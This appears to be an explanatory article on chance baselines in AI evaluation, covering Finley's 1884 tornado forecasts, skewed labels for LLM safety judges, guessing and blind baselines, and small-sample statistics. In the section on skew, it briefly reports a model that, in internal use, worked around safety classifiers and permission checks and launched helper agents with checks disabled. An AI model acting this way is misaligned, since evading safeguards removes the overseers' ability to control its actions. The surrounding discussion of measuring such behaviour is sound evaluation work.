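# What chance performance means in AI evaluations with skewed outcomes

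## Accuracy, rare outcomes and what to compare a score with

In AI evaluations, chance performance is the score a system would reach without the ability being tested. Interpreting a score requires knowing this figure. For example, 60% is a strong result on questions with ten equally likely options, but a poor one on yes/no questions where 90% of the right answers are "no". The comparison goes wrong most easily when one outcome is much more common than the other, because a system can then score very high by always giving the common answer. Safety evaluations can have this problem, since a well-trained chatbot gives far more safe replies than unsafe ones. Weather forecasters encountered the same problem in 1884, and their dispute over it produced several of the measures that AI evaluators use today.

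### Finley's tornadoes

In March 1884 Sergeant John P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day he used the latest weather map to classify conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. A "favourable" forecast counted as right if observers reported a funnel cloud inside the district during that time. By the end of May he had made 2,803 forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into one table.

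| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored himself by the percentage of his forecasts that were correct. This was 28 plus 2,680 out of 2,803, or 96.6%, and his article in the *American Meteorological Journal* that July gave the figures without comment. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a letter in *Science* from mid-August, signed only "G.", which said that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes for a whole season and average 95%. In September, G. K. Gilbert calculated from Finley's data that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

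Gilbert said Finley's "serious fallacy" was to assume that a tornado and the absence of one are equally hard to predict. To correct for this, he calculated how many hits Finley would have had by luck. Finley forecast a tornado on 100 of 2,803 occasions, and tornadoes occurred on 51, so random forecasts would have coincided with a tornado about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 times. Gilbert subtracted those lucky hits from Finley's 28 hits and gave him a score of 0.216 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

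The philosopher C. S. Peirce used a different method in *Science* that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random one the rest, and calculated that the infallible share would have to be 0.523 to yield Finley's table. In December the mathematician M. H. Doolittle submitted a paper with another formula, which gives 0.142. Within six months, people had used the same counts to score Finley's forecasts at 0.966, 0.523, 0.216 and 0.142.

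In 1888 Doolittle returned to Finley's forecasts and subtracted from their accuracy the correct forecasts expected by chance, both of tornado and of no tornado. This gives 0.355, by the same arithmetic as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that studies of AI judges now routinely report. Doolittle did not recommend the score, writing that taking chance out of such mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

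Finley did have some skill. His 28 hits are about 15 times what luck would have given him, as Ebert and Milne point out. But he scored lower than a forecaster who always answers "no". Each time a forecaster predicts a tornado, he gains one correct forecast over that constant answer if the tornado comes and loses one if it does not. The difference in accuracy is therefore his hits minus his false alarms, divided by the number of forecasts. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he got 44 fewer forecasts right, which put him 1.6 percentage points below the constant answer. The 23 tornadoes he missed do not affect the difference, because the constant answer missed them too. Finley's monthly figures, which Murphy reprints, fit this rule. In March he had 6 hits and 37 false alarms and fell well short of the constant answer. In the eight-hour forecasts for May he had 8 hits and 2 false alarms,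 and beat it by 98.6% to 97.5%.

Trying to raise accuracy can also make forecasts less useful. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, notes that Finley predicted tornadoes almost twice as often as observers reported them, and that he could have removed the excess by tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only on heads. He would then have had about 14 hits and 37 false alarms, which would have raised his accuracy to 97.4% but cut the share of tornadoes he caught from 55% to 27%. A missed tornado generally does more harm than a false alarm, so people who forecast rare disasters tend to predict more of them than occur. Stephenson also suspects that the gap between forecasts and reports was due more to thinly spread observers than to Finley's method, in which case some of the 72 false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported.

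### The same table for an AI judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that follows written instructions to grade or compare the outputs of other models. A safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a model trained for the narrower job of sorting text into safe and unsafe. Developers often run one alongside a chatbot to block whatever the classifier flags.

Both can be right or wrong in the same four ways as Finley. Suppose that an LLM judge reads 1,000 chatbot responses, and that careful human reviewers have already found 50 of them unsafe. A collection like this, with trusted human labels, is called a labelled set. The judge's verdicts are as follows.

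| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict: unsafe | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Judge's verdict: safe | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The class that a test looks for is the positive class, however unwelcome its members may be. Here it is the unsafe responses, and for Finley it was the tornadoes. Five rates describe the table:

- Prevalence is the share of cases that truly belong to the positive class: 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Finley's was 1.8%.
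- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true positives that the judge marks positive: 40 of 50, or 0.80. Finley's was 0.55.
- Specificity is the share of true negatives that the judge marks negative: 912 of 950, or 0.96. Finley's was 0.97.
- Precision is the share of cases marked positive that truly are positive: 40 of 78, or 0.51. Finley's was 0.28.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the judge gets right: 952 of 1,000, or 95.2%.

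Sensitivity and specificity each concern one kind of case, so neither changes merely because a labelled set holds more or fewer unsafe responses. Accuracy mixes the two:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With the example's numbers, accuracy is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.952. Specificity has a weight of 95% in this sum. If the judge caught 20 unsafe responses instead of 40, its accuracy would fall only from 95.2% to 93.2%, which a reader of a results table could easily miss.

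Calling every response safe gives an accuracy of 95.0%, and the judge's accuracy is 0.2 percentage points higher. Whether this makes the judge "better than chance" depends on which of three different comparisons is meant.

### Three meanings of "better than chance"

The most familiar baseline is uniform guessing, which means choosing each of k options with probability 1/k. With two labels, uniform guessing is right half the time, whatever the prevalence. The judge's 95.2% is far above 50%, but labelling everything safe without reading it scores 95.0%, so beating uniform guessing on skewed data is no evidence of ability.

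A harder standard is the constant baseline, the score of a system that gives the same answer to every case, usually the most common one. Finley's forecasts failed this comparison. The judge passes it by two responses in a thousand, because it caught 40 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 38 safe ones. The judge and the constant answer differ only on those 78 flagged responses, and a coin toss would be expected to produce a split like 40 to 38. Another thousand responses from the same chatbot could easily reverse the order.

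So could a small change in prevalence. A judge with this sensitivity and specificity beats "everything is safe" only where more than one response in 21, about 4.8%, is unsafe. Take it to a chatbot with 4% unsafe responses and its expected accuracy goes up, to 95.4%, yet it now loses to the constant answer, which gets 96.0%. At 20% unsafe its accuracy drops to 92.8% and it wins by almost 13 points. The judge is equally good at its job in all three places. (When "safe" is the constant answer, the condition for beating it is just that precision exceeds one half, which the judge's 0.51 barely does.)

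The remaining comparison, Gilbert's, tests whether a system's answers depend on the case at all by comparing it with a system that gives the same mix of answers at random. The judge flags 78 of 1,000 responses. If those flags were placed at random, they would catch an average of 78 × 50 / 1,000 = 3.9 unsafe responses. The judge caught 40, about ten times as many. It flags 80% of the unsafe responses and 4% of the safe ones, whereas a system that ignores the case, whether it answers at random or always gives the same answer, flags both kinds at the same rate, apart from sampling luck. Ebert and Milne give a quick check, which is whether the product of the two correct counts is larger than the product of the two wrong counts. For the judge, the products are 40 × 912 = 36,480 and 38 × 10 = 380. This result is not in doubt, unlike the judge's two-response lead over the constant answer.

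| Accuracy | Finley | Example judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Random answers in the system's own proportions | 94.7% | 88.0% |
| Constant answer ("no tornado", "safe") | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| Actual | 96.6% | 95.2% |

A judge can pass Gilbert's test and still be close to useless. Given a large enough sample, a judge that flagged 6% of unsafe responses and 4% of safe ones would pass. The test detects a signal but doesn't measure its strength, which is what Peirce and Doolittle were trying to quantify.

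A judge can also be useful even if it is less accurate than a constant answer. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) tested two judges on 1,000 labelled cases, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge had an accuracy of 85% and the other 90%, while their counts imply that a judge that never reported a violation would have had 91.7%. On accuracy alone, accepting every response would have been better than using either judge. Yet the less accurate judge caught 76% of the violations while flagging 15% of the acceptable responses, which would have made it useful to a team that wanted to find violations.

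Scores are easier to interpret when evaluators report all three baselines, as *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does. Its benchmark has audio models name the emotion in a recording. On recordings of laughter, sighs and other wordless sounds, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 15.7% of the time. Uniform guessing would give 12.5%, so the model did a little better than chance by that standard. Naming the most common emotion every time would give 32.6%, more than twice the model's score. Assigning the model's own answers to recordings at random would give 9.3%, so its answers did seem to be related to the sounds. With only the uniform baseline, readers could have mistaken a weak result for a small success. They would have missed the signal in the model's answers if the paper had compared its score only with always naming the most common emotion.

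### Where skew comes from in AI evaluation

Sometimes the skew is in the answer key. In another part of the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues gave the models written transcripts of emotionally flat sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", for which the right answer is always "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, by coincidence the same figure as Finley's. That is far above the 12.5% expected from uniform guessing, but below the 100% from always answering "neutral". Because every item has the same answer, we can't tell from the score whether the model can distinguish neutral sentences from emotional ones. The researchers included this condition as a contrast with recordings of the same kind of sentence spoken with feeling. In the recordings the right answers vary, the constant-answer baseline is 16.9%, and the model scored 34.9%.

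In safety work, the skew more often comes from the behaviour itself, because violations are rare. Evaluators could in principle build labelled sets that are half violations, but Collot and colleagues explain that they seldom do, because nobody knows the labels while collecting the cases, rare behaviour is expensive to find, and discarding surplus safe cases wastes costly human labelling. The problem grows as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives the share of clearly harmful requests to which the model replied harmlessly. Through the programming interface with no further instructions, the share was 94.67%, which leaves about 53 harmful replies per 1,000 requests, close to the 50 in the running example. In the company's consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it was 99.53%. If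 we treat Anthropic's grading as correct, a judge that passed every reply from the app would be right 99.5% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 replies would contain about five harmful ones for estimating a real judge's sensitivity.

The opposite error on the same model is rarer still. Anthropic found that the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the app and none through the bare interface. A sample with no refusals can't be used to measure how well a judge detects them. In Anthropic's own internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A monitor that never flagged this behavior would have an accuracy above 99.99%.

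Labels can also be skewed the other way, with violations far more common than non-violations. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system that generates attacks on language models and has several judges confirm the failures, treats adversarial testing of a weak model as an extreme case of skewed labels. When nearly every attack succeeds, a judge that always answers "violation" looks accurate, and the evaluator has too few non-violations to measure specificity.

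The prevalence in such a test depends on the prompts, the model and the question, and changing any of them can change it a great deal. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges answer six yes/no questions about each response from GPT-4o Mini, including whether the model had refused. GPT-4o Mini mostly refused or gave stock disclaimers when the prompts concerned violence, self-harm or crime. It almost never refused when they concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, so a judge could answer "no" to the refusal question every time and almost always be right. One judge, Command-A, gave matching refusal verdicts across translations of those responses 99.89% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was 0.00.

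## How the guessing baseline of a benchmark is set

A guessing baseline depends on what the imagined guesser knows. Someone who knows only the list of options will score lower than someone who has also heard that most of the right answers are "yes". Benchmark authors use four main versions, and one formula covers them all. Suppose option i is the right answer to a share q_i of the questions, and the guesser gives it a share g_i of the time without looking at the question. With k options,

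expected accuracy = g_1 × q_1 + g_2 × q_2 + … + g_k × q_k

The versions differ only in how the guesser sets the g's. The table shows each version for a yes/no test where 70% of the right answers are "yes" and a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time. The last column rescales an accuracy of 72%, as explained below.

| Baseline | How often the guesser gives each option | Formula | Expected accuracy | 72% rescaled |
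|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | Equally often | 1/k | 50% | 0.44 |
| Proportional guessing | As often as it is right | Sum of q_i² | 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% | 0.33 |
| Constant baseline | Always the commonest right answer | Largest q_i | 70% | 0.07 |
| Model-frequency baseline | As often as the model gives it | Sum of g_i × q_i | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% | 0.18 |

Uniform guessing scores 1/k however lopsided the answer key is, as Yauney and Mimno prove in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024).

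The formula is a weighted average of the q's, so no choice of g's can make it exceed the largest q. The constant baseline is therefore the highest expected score for answers that ignore the case. A system that reads part of the case, such as the options without the question, may do better, and blind baselines test for this. Chen and colleagues' paper on audio models calls guessing in proportion to the key the "Bayes-optimal random baseline", but here it scores 58%, while always answering "yes" scores 70%. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026), a statistical review, also uses proportional guessing. In its example of two classes at odds of 9 to 1, proportional guessing scores 0.82, while a constant answer would score 0.90.

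When every option is right equally often, all four baselines equal 1/k, which is a good reason to shuffle the options of a multiple-choice test. *ViSTA* (2026), a study of how models read patients' clinical measurements over time, checked its shuffling. For each category of question, it found the letter that was most often right in a separate training set, then gave that letter as the answer to all 200 test questions in the category. The average score was 25.55%, against 25% for uniform guessing. Single categories ranged from 21.0% to 30.5%, about the spread expected from chance with 200 questions. Choosing the letter from the training set avoids an upward bias, since the most common letter in the test key always scores at least 25%.

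### Rescaling a score

To compare results across tests with different baselines, evaluators often rescale them:

rescaled score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The rescaled score is the accuracy minus the baseline, divided by the difference between a perfect score and the baseline. It is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 72% on the yes/no test becomes 0.44 against uniform guessing, which suggests the model is almost halfway from guessing to a perfect score. Against the constant baseline of 70%, which comes from always giving the more common answer, it becomes 0.07.

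Both numbers are correct. Out of every 100 questions, this model gets right 66 of the 70 whose answer is "yes" and 6 of the 30 whose answer is "no". Assigning its 90 "yes" and 10 "no" answers at random would get 63 and 3 right on average. The model's answers therefore depend somewhat on the questions, and its score of 0.18 against the model-frequency baseline (the same arithmetic as Cohen's kappa) reflects this. But always answering "yes" would get 70 right, only two fewer than the model.

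A rescaled score is hard to interpret unless its author names the baseline. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures how often a model's answers agree with its own later evaluations of them, uses a baseline of 1/2 for yes/no judgements and 1/5 for five-option multiple choice. This puts the formats on one scale. But both baselines assume uniform guessing, so when one judgement is much more common than the other, an evaluator that nearly always gives the common one can score well above zero.

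### How recent benchmarks choose

When the number of options, k, varies between questions, the uniform baseline is the average of 1/k over the questions, not 1 divided by the average k. If half the questions have two options and half have ten, guessing scores 30% on average, whereas 1 divided by the average of six options is 17%. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses the average of 1/k, which is 25.04% for its 3,842 questions.

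Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, make the correction question by question. Their benchmark asks about artistic intent in films, paintings, stage performances and games, and the questions with a single right answer have between four and eight options. For each one they compute

chance-adjusted accuracy = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then take the average. A right answer always counts as 1. A wrong answer counts as −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 with four options and −0.14 with eight, so uniform guessing averages zero on either kind. The uniform baseline is fair here because the key is close to even. In an analysis of 28 models on questions with five or more options, the models chose option A 30.9% of the time, although it was right only 15.9% of the time. A habit like that would raise scores on a test whose key also favoured A,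 but on this one it earns nothing.

The guessing baseline is harder to define when several options can be right at once. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, has 588 questions on threat intelligence with six options each, and a model must select exactly the right set. A guesser that picks a number of options at random, and then selects that many at random, would score 1.7%. One that always selects two, the most common number of right answers, would score 2.9%. The paper gives these as the ends of the plausible range, but a guesser that always selects one option would score higher. By the paper's counts, 201 of the questions have a single right answer, and this guesser would get one in six of those right, for a score of 201/588 × 1/6, or 5.7%. Selecting two scores lower, even though more questions have two right answers, because there are 15 possible pairs and only six single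 options.

Other benchmarks report a constant baseline alongside the uniform one. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow events through a video, such as which of three shuffled cups hides an object. Its "frequency" baseline always gives the most common answer for each task. Only two models, both versions of Google's Gemini, beat this baseline, and by a modest margin. Every open model scored below it, while people scored 90.5%. The paper also tests coding agents on a subset of 39 questions. OpenAI's Codex scored 53.4% against a frequency baseline of 50.8%, a lead of about one question.

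The two baselines can support opposite headlines. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a database of grammar into 192 multiple-choice questions, such as how large a language's consonant inventory is, and asked each one about every language for which the database has an answer. Averaged over the 192 questions, the results were:

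| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.234 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o | 0.367 |
| Constant baseline (commonest answer to each question) | 0.539 |

All three models scored above uniform guessing and far below the constant baseline. GPT-4o's average rescales to 0.17 against uniform guessing and −0.37 against the constant baseline. The paper describes every model as well above chance, which overstates Gemma's lead of 1.2 points over uniform guessing.

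The models' loss to the constant baseline doesn't quite establish Arčon and colleagues' conclusion that the models have knowledge of broad patterns across languages but lack finer, language-specific knowledge. The baseline uses information the models weren't given, namely which answer to each question fits most of the documented languages. A model could lack that information and still have a good deal of knowledge about particular languages. In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, GPT-4o answered about 70% of questions correctly for Hebrew and English, and its accuracy fell steeply for languages with little presence online, so it probably has much better knowledge of some grammars than others. The result does show that anyone filling gaps in the database would do better, on average, by entering the most common value than by asking GPT-4o.

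A model-frequency baseline, the score a model's answers would get if assigned to the cases at random, comes closer to showing whether the answers depend on the case. In one condition of their benchmark, Chen and colleagues gave models transcripts of sarcastic remarks and asked what emotion the words express. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 31.0% against a model-frequency baseline of 27.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.8% against a baseline of 10.0%. Rescaled so that 0 is the model's baseline and 1 is a perfect score, these results are 0.05 and 0.24. The words therefore influenced the two models' answers to very different degrees, although their accuracies were almost equal. Neither model reached the constant baseline of 39.0%.

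### How far luck can carry a guesser

So far each baseline has been a single number, the average over many imagined guessers. Any one guesser will land above or below it. If each of n answers independently has a probability b of being right, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of the accuracy is

√(b × (1 − b) / n)

The standard deviation of a coin-tossing guesser's score is 5 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.6 points on 1,000. A binomial test gives the probability that guessing would score at least as high as the model did. If that probability is very low, luck is a poor explanation of the score.

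The outcome again depends on the baseline. If the model with 72% accuracy took a yes/no test of 200 questions, it got 144 right. Someone tossing a coin would do this well less than once in a million attempts. Against the constant baseline, only the 20 questions the model answered "no" matter, because it gave the same answer as the constant guesser on the other 180. It got 12 of the 20 right and 8 wrong, and a fair coin would give a split at least that good about one time in four. To test whether the answers depend on the questions at all, we can compare the 12 correct "no" answers with the 6 we would expect on average if the 20 were placed at random. Random placement would produce 12 or more in well under 1% of cases. So this model clearly beats a coin, and its answers almost certainly depend on the questions, but it may be no more accurate than always answering "yes".

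Random guessing is more likely to produce a score well above chance when a test is small or is attempted many times. The Winograd Schema Challenge has 273 items, which ask which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, as in a sentence about a delivery truck that zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019) calculated in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that a random classifier has a 4% chance (closer to 4.5% before rounding) of scoring above 55% on the test. If ten random classifiers take it, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is 1 − 0.955^10, or about 37%.

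Several systems of the time scored in this range. A single language model got 54.6%, and the smallest GPT-2, under one of two scoring methods, got 55.7%. It would not be surprising if the best of ten random classifiers matched either score. The largest GPT-2 in the study, with 774 million parameters, reached 69.2%, which luck can't explain.

### The best of many attempts

Researchers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score. Yauney and Mimno argue that it is fair to compare this score with the best score from the same number of random classifiers. The expected value of that random best score can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

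Let F(x) be the probability that one random classifier gets at most x answers right out of n. The best of t classifiers gets at most x right only if all of them do, and since they guess independently, the probability of this is F(x)^t. The probability that the best gets exactly x right is therefore F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t. Weighting each possible x by this probability and dividing by n gives

expected maximum accuracy = (1/n) × sum over x of x × [F(x)^t − F(x − 1)^t]

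With t = 1, this is the ordinary uniform baseline. On a yes/no test of 100 questions, ten attempts raise it from 50% to 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 attempts to raise it that far. The same reasoning gives a test based on the probability that the best of t random classifiers gets at least x answers right. That probability is 1 − F(x − 1)^t, the formula used to calculate the 37% in the Winograd case.

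Yauney and Mimno first applied this baseline to experiments they had deliberately made difficult. They ran six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision, on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each, and in most cases chose the best of 200 prompts. The best prompt beat uniform guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the expected best of the random classifiers. Most of these 56 cases came from a few tasks, including identifying languages, formal fallacies and guessing a film from a string of emoji.

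They then reanalysed results that other researchers had published, and overturned far fewer.

| Published results | Attempts per result | Above uniform guessing | Of these, not above the expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction wordings, BIG-bench Hard | 10 | 152 | 5 (3.3%) |
| Instruction wordings, BIG-bench Lite | 10 | 116 | 7 (6.0%) |
| Prompt formats, Llama-2-70B | 320 | 51 | 5 (9.8%) |

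That makes 17 of 319 results, about one in 19. The published experiments used stronger models, and either few attempts or large tests (1,000 questions per task in the last row). The problem may be more common than these cases suggest, because readers usually can't check for it. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference on language processing, Yauney and Mimno found three that reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times the questions had been used.

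The expected maximum can be too strict a baseline. Different prompts to one model tend to produce overlapping answers, so 200 prompts offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 200 independent guessers. The expected maximum is also an average, which the best random classifier will often exceed, so narrowly beating it proves little. Although it corrects for luck, it doesn't correct for skew. On the yes/no test with 200 questions, the expected best score of 200 random classifiers is about 60%. A prompt that made a model answer "yes" to everything would easily beat that with 70%, because 70% of the correct answers are "yes".

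A better check is to score the chosen prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it. Yauney and Mimno did this by repeatedly splitting each task, and found that the best prompt beat uniform guessing on the new questions 73% of the time. Comparing the prompt's earlier score with the ordinary baseline predicted the outcome correctly in 82% of cases, and comparing it with the expected maximum did so in 79%. The ordinary baseline's accuracy came mostly from predicting success, and always predicting success would have been right 73% of the time. The expected maximum gave fewer false predictions of success. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns this check into a reporting procedure. The procedure freezes a shortlist of prompts and splits a fresh set of questions many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each prompt gets and the other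 supplies the score. In the paper's experiments, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning a prompt had helped.

Selection inflates the scores of capable models too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this inflation for the top of a leaderboard. They draw many smaller samples from the benchmark's tasks, re-rank the models on each, and measure how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds that model's score on the full set. They then scale the result to the size of the full benchmark to get the expected inflation. Across 14 benchmarks, the expected inflation for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

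On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, two of 173 systems tied for the lead at 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. This inflation comes from the sampling of tasks, not from leaked answers, so a private test set doesn't remove it.

### When the rare class has only a few cases

A rate measured on a rare class depends on far fewer questions than the whole test contains. The example judge in the previous section read 1,000 responses, but its sensitivity of 0.80 is based on only the 50 unsafe ones, of which it caught 40. The 95% interval for that sensitivity is about 0.67 to 0.89. Its specificity of 0.96 is based on 950 safe responses, so the interval is narrower, at 0.95 to 0.97. The judge may be missing anywhere between a ninth and a third of unsafe responses, and labelling more safe responses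 would not narrow that range.

These intervals use Wilson's method, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples. The usual textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the standard error is zero and the textbook interval has no width. This can easily happen with rare classes, such as the five or so harmful replies expected per 1,000 in Anthropic's consumer app. If a judge caught all five, the textbook interval would include only 100%, while Wilson's would run from 57% to 100%. If it caught four, Wilson's would run from 38% to 96%.

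The same difficulty arises when a safety test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result. This is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, so a test with no failures in 300 trials still allows a rate of about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to the size of existing safety benchmarks. A model that passes all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, could plausibly have a failure rate as high as 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

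Kaur objects to the conclusion that clean results are worthless. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for it. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. So a benchmark of this size can provide a lot of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

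Even these figures assume that the trials are independent, but safety prompts often come in groups of paraphrases. If 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a group, they would provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts. Sampling several replies to one prompt has a similar effect. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts after sampling five replies to each. Because the card counts prompts, readers can't calculate from the published numbers how often the individual replies, which are what users receive, were harmful.

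## Scores earned without the ability being tested

All the baselines in the previous section assume a guesser who never reads the question. Models do read it, and they can often find the answer from the wording, the options or general knowledge, without the ability being tested. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from what it knows about refrigerators, without looking at the one in the picture. On questions like this, the score expected from uniform guessing is too low a baseline.

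A blind baseline is the score of a model that doesn't get the evidence the test should require. Evaluators find it in three steps:

1. Withhold the evidence, which may be an image, a video or the question itself.
2. Keep everything else the same, including the options, the prompt and the program that reads and marks the answers.
3. Compare the model's score with uniform guessing, to see how much the remaining text gives away, and with its score on the complete test, to see how much the evidence adds.

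### Video questions without the video

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, did this for six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about videos. They ran Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same questions with and without the video. They also tried five rules that use no model: pick the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one most like the other options, or the one least like them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

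| Benchmark | Uniform guessing | Best simple rule | Model without video | Model with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 80.6 |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 68.2 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 82.6 |

Without the video, the model beat uniform guessing by 6.2 points (Perception Test) to 27.6 points (EgoSchema). The best simple rule beat uniform guessing by 2.9 to 9.7 points, though these margins are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the results.

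Without the video, the model kept 51% of its accuracy on average, but its scores with and without video both include lucky guesses. If we subtract the accuracy of uniform guessing from each, the model kept 29% of its lead over chance, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema.

In another condition, Piercy and colleagues showed the model the video but hid the question and options, and told it to reply with a single letter. Its accuracy fell to within 0.6 points of uniform guessing on five benchmarks and to 2.5 points below it on Perception Test. A habit of choosing certain letters therefore can't explain the blind scores. Because the question and options were hidden together, the result doesn't show which of them helped the model. A blind score also doesn't show whether the model reasoned from general knowledge or saw the test's answers in training.

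The wording of the prompt can change a blind score too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images or videos from six benchmarks without telling the models, and four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, including lucky guesses. Leading models often described, in confident detail, images they had not been given. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the prompt unchanged. A blind test in which the model is told the image is missing can therefore underestimate how much the model gets from the text in a normal run.

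A benchmark can also seem free of clues to its answers because the model used to check it was too weak to find them. In *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) built a test of memory for everyday activities that people had recorded with camera glasses. They gave 1,017 of its questions to Qwen3-8B, a small language model, without the recordings. It scored 23.8%, against 25% for uniform guessing, and they concluded that the text reveals very little about the answers. But they also evaluated much larger models, which may know more and notice more. In addition, one of the four options is "unanswerable", a sensible choice for a model without the recording. Choosing it would lower the model's score on answerable questions even if their wording contained clues.

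### Training a model on the test itself

An ordinary blind test shows what a model can already answer without the evidence, but the model might do much better after learning the test's regularities. Brown and colleagues measure this by cross-validation. They split a benchmark's questions at random into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and right answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this so that each part is held out once, then average the results. The model never trains on a question it later answers, so whatever it gains must come from patterns the questions share.

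The scores below are the average probability that the model gave to the right option. For questions with a numerical answer, they reflect how close the model's answer was to the right one.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
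| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench test spatial understanding with questions generated from templates, and the answers are lopsided. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". CV-Bench has 64 questions about whether books or another object is closer, and the books are closer in 60 of them.

MMStar is the control because its designers picked questions they thought could not be answered without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5), so both benchmarks would have passed an ordinary blind test. Training then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

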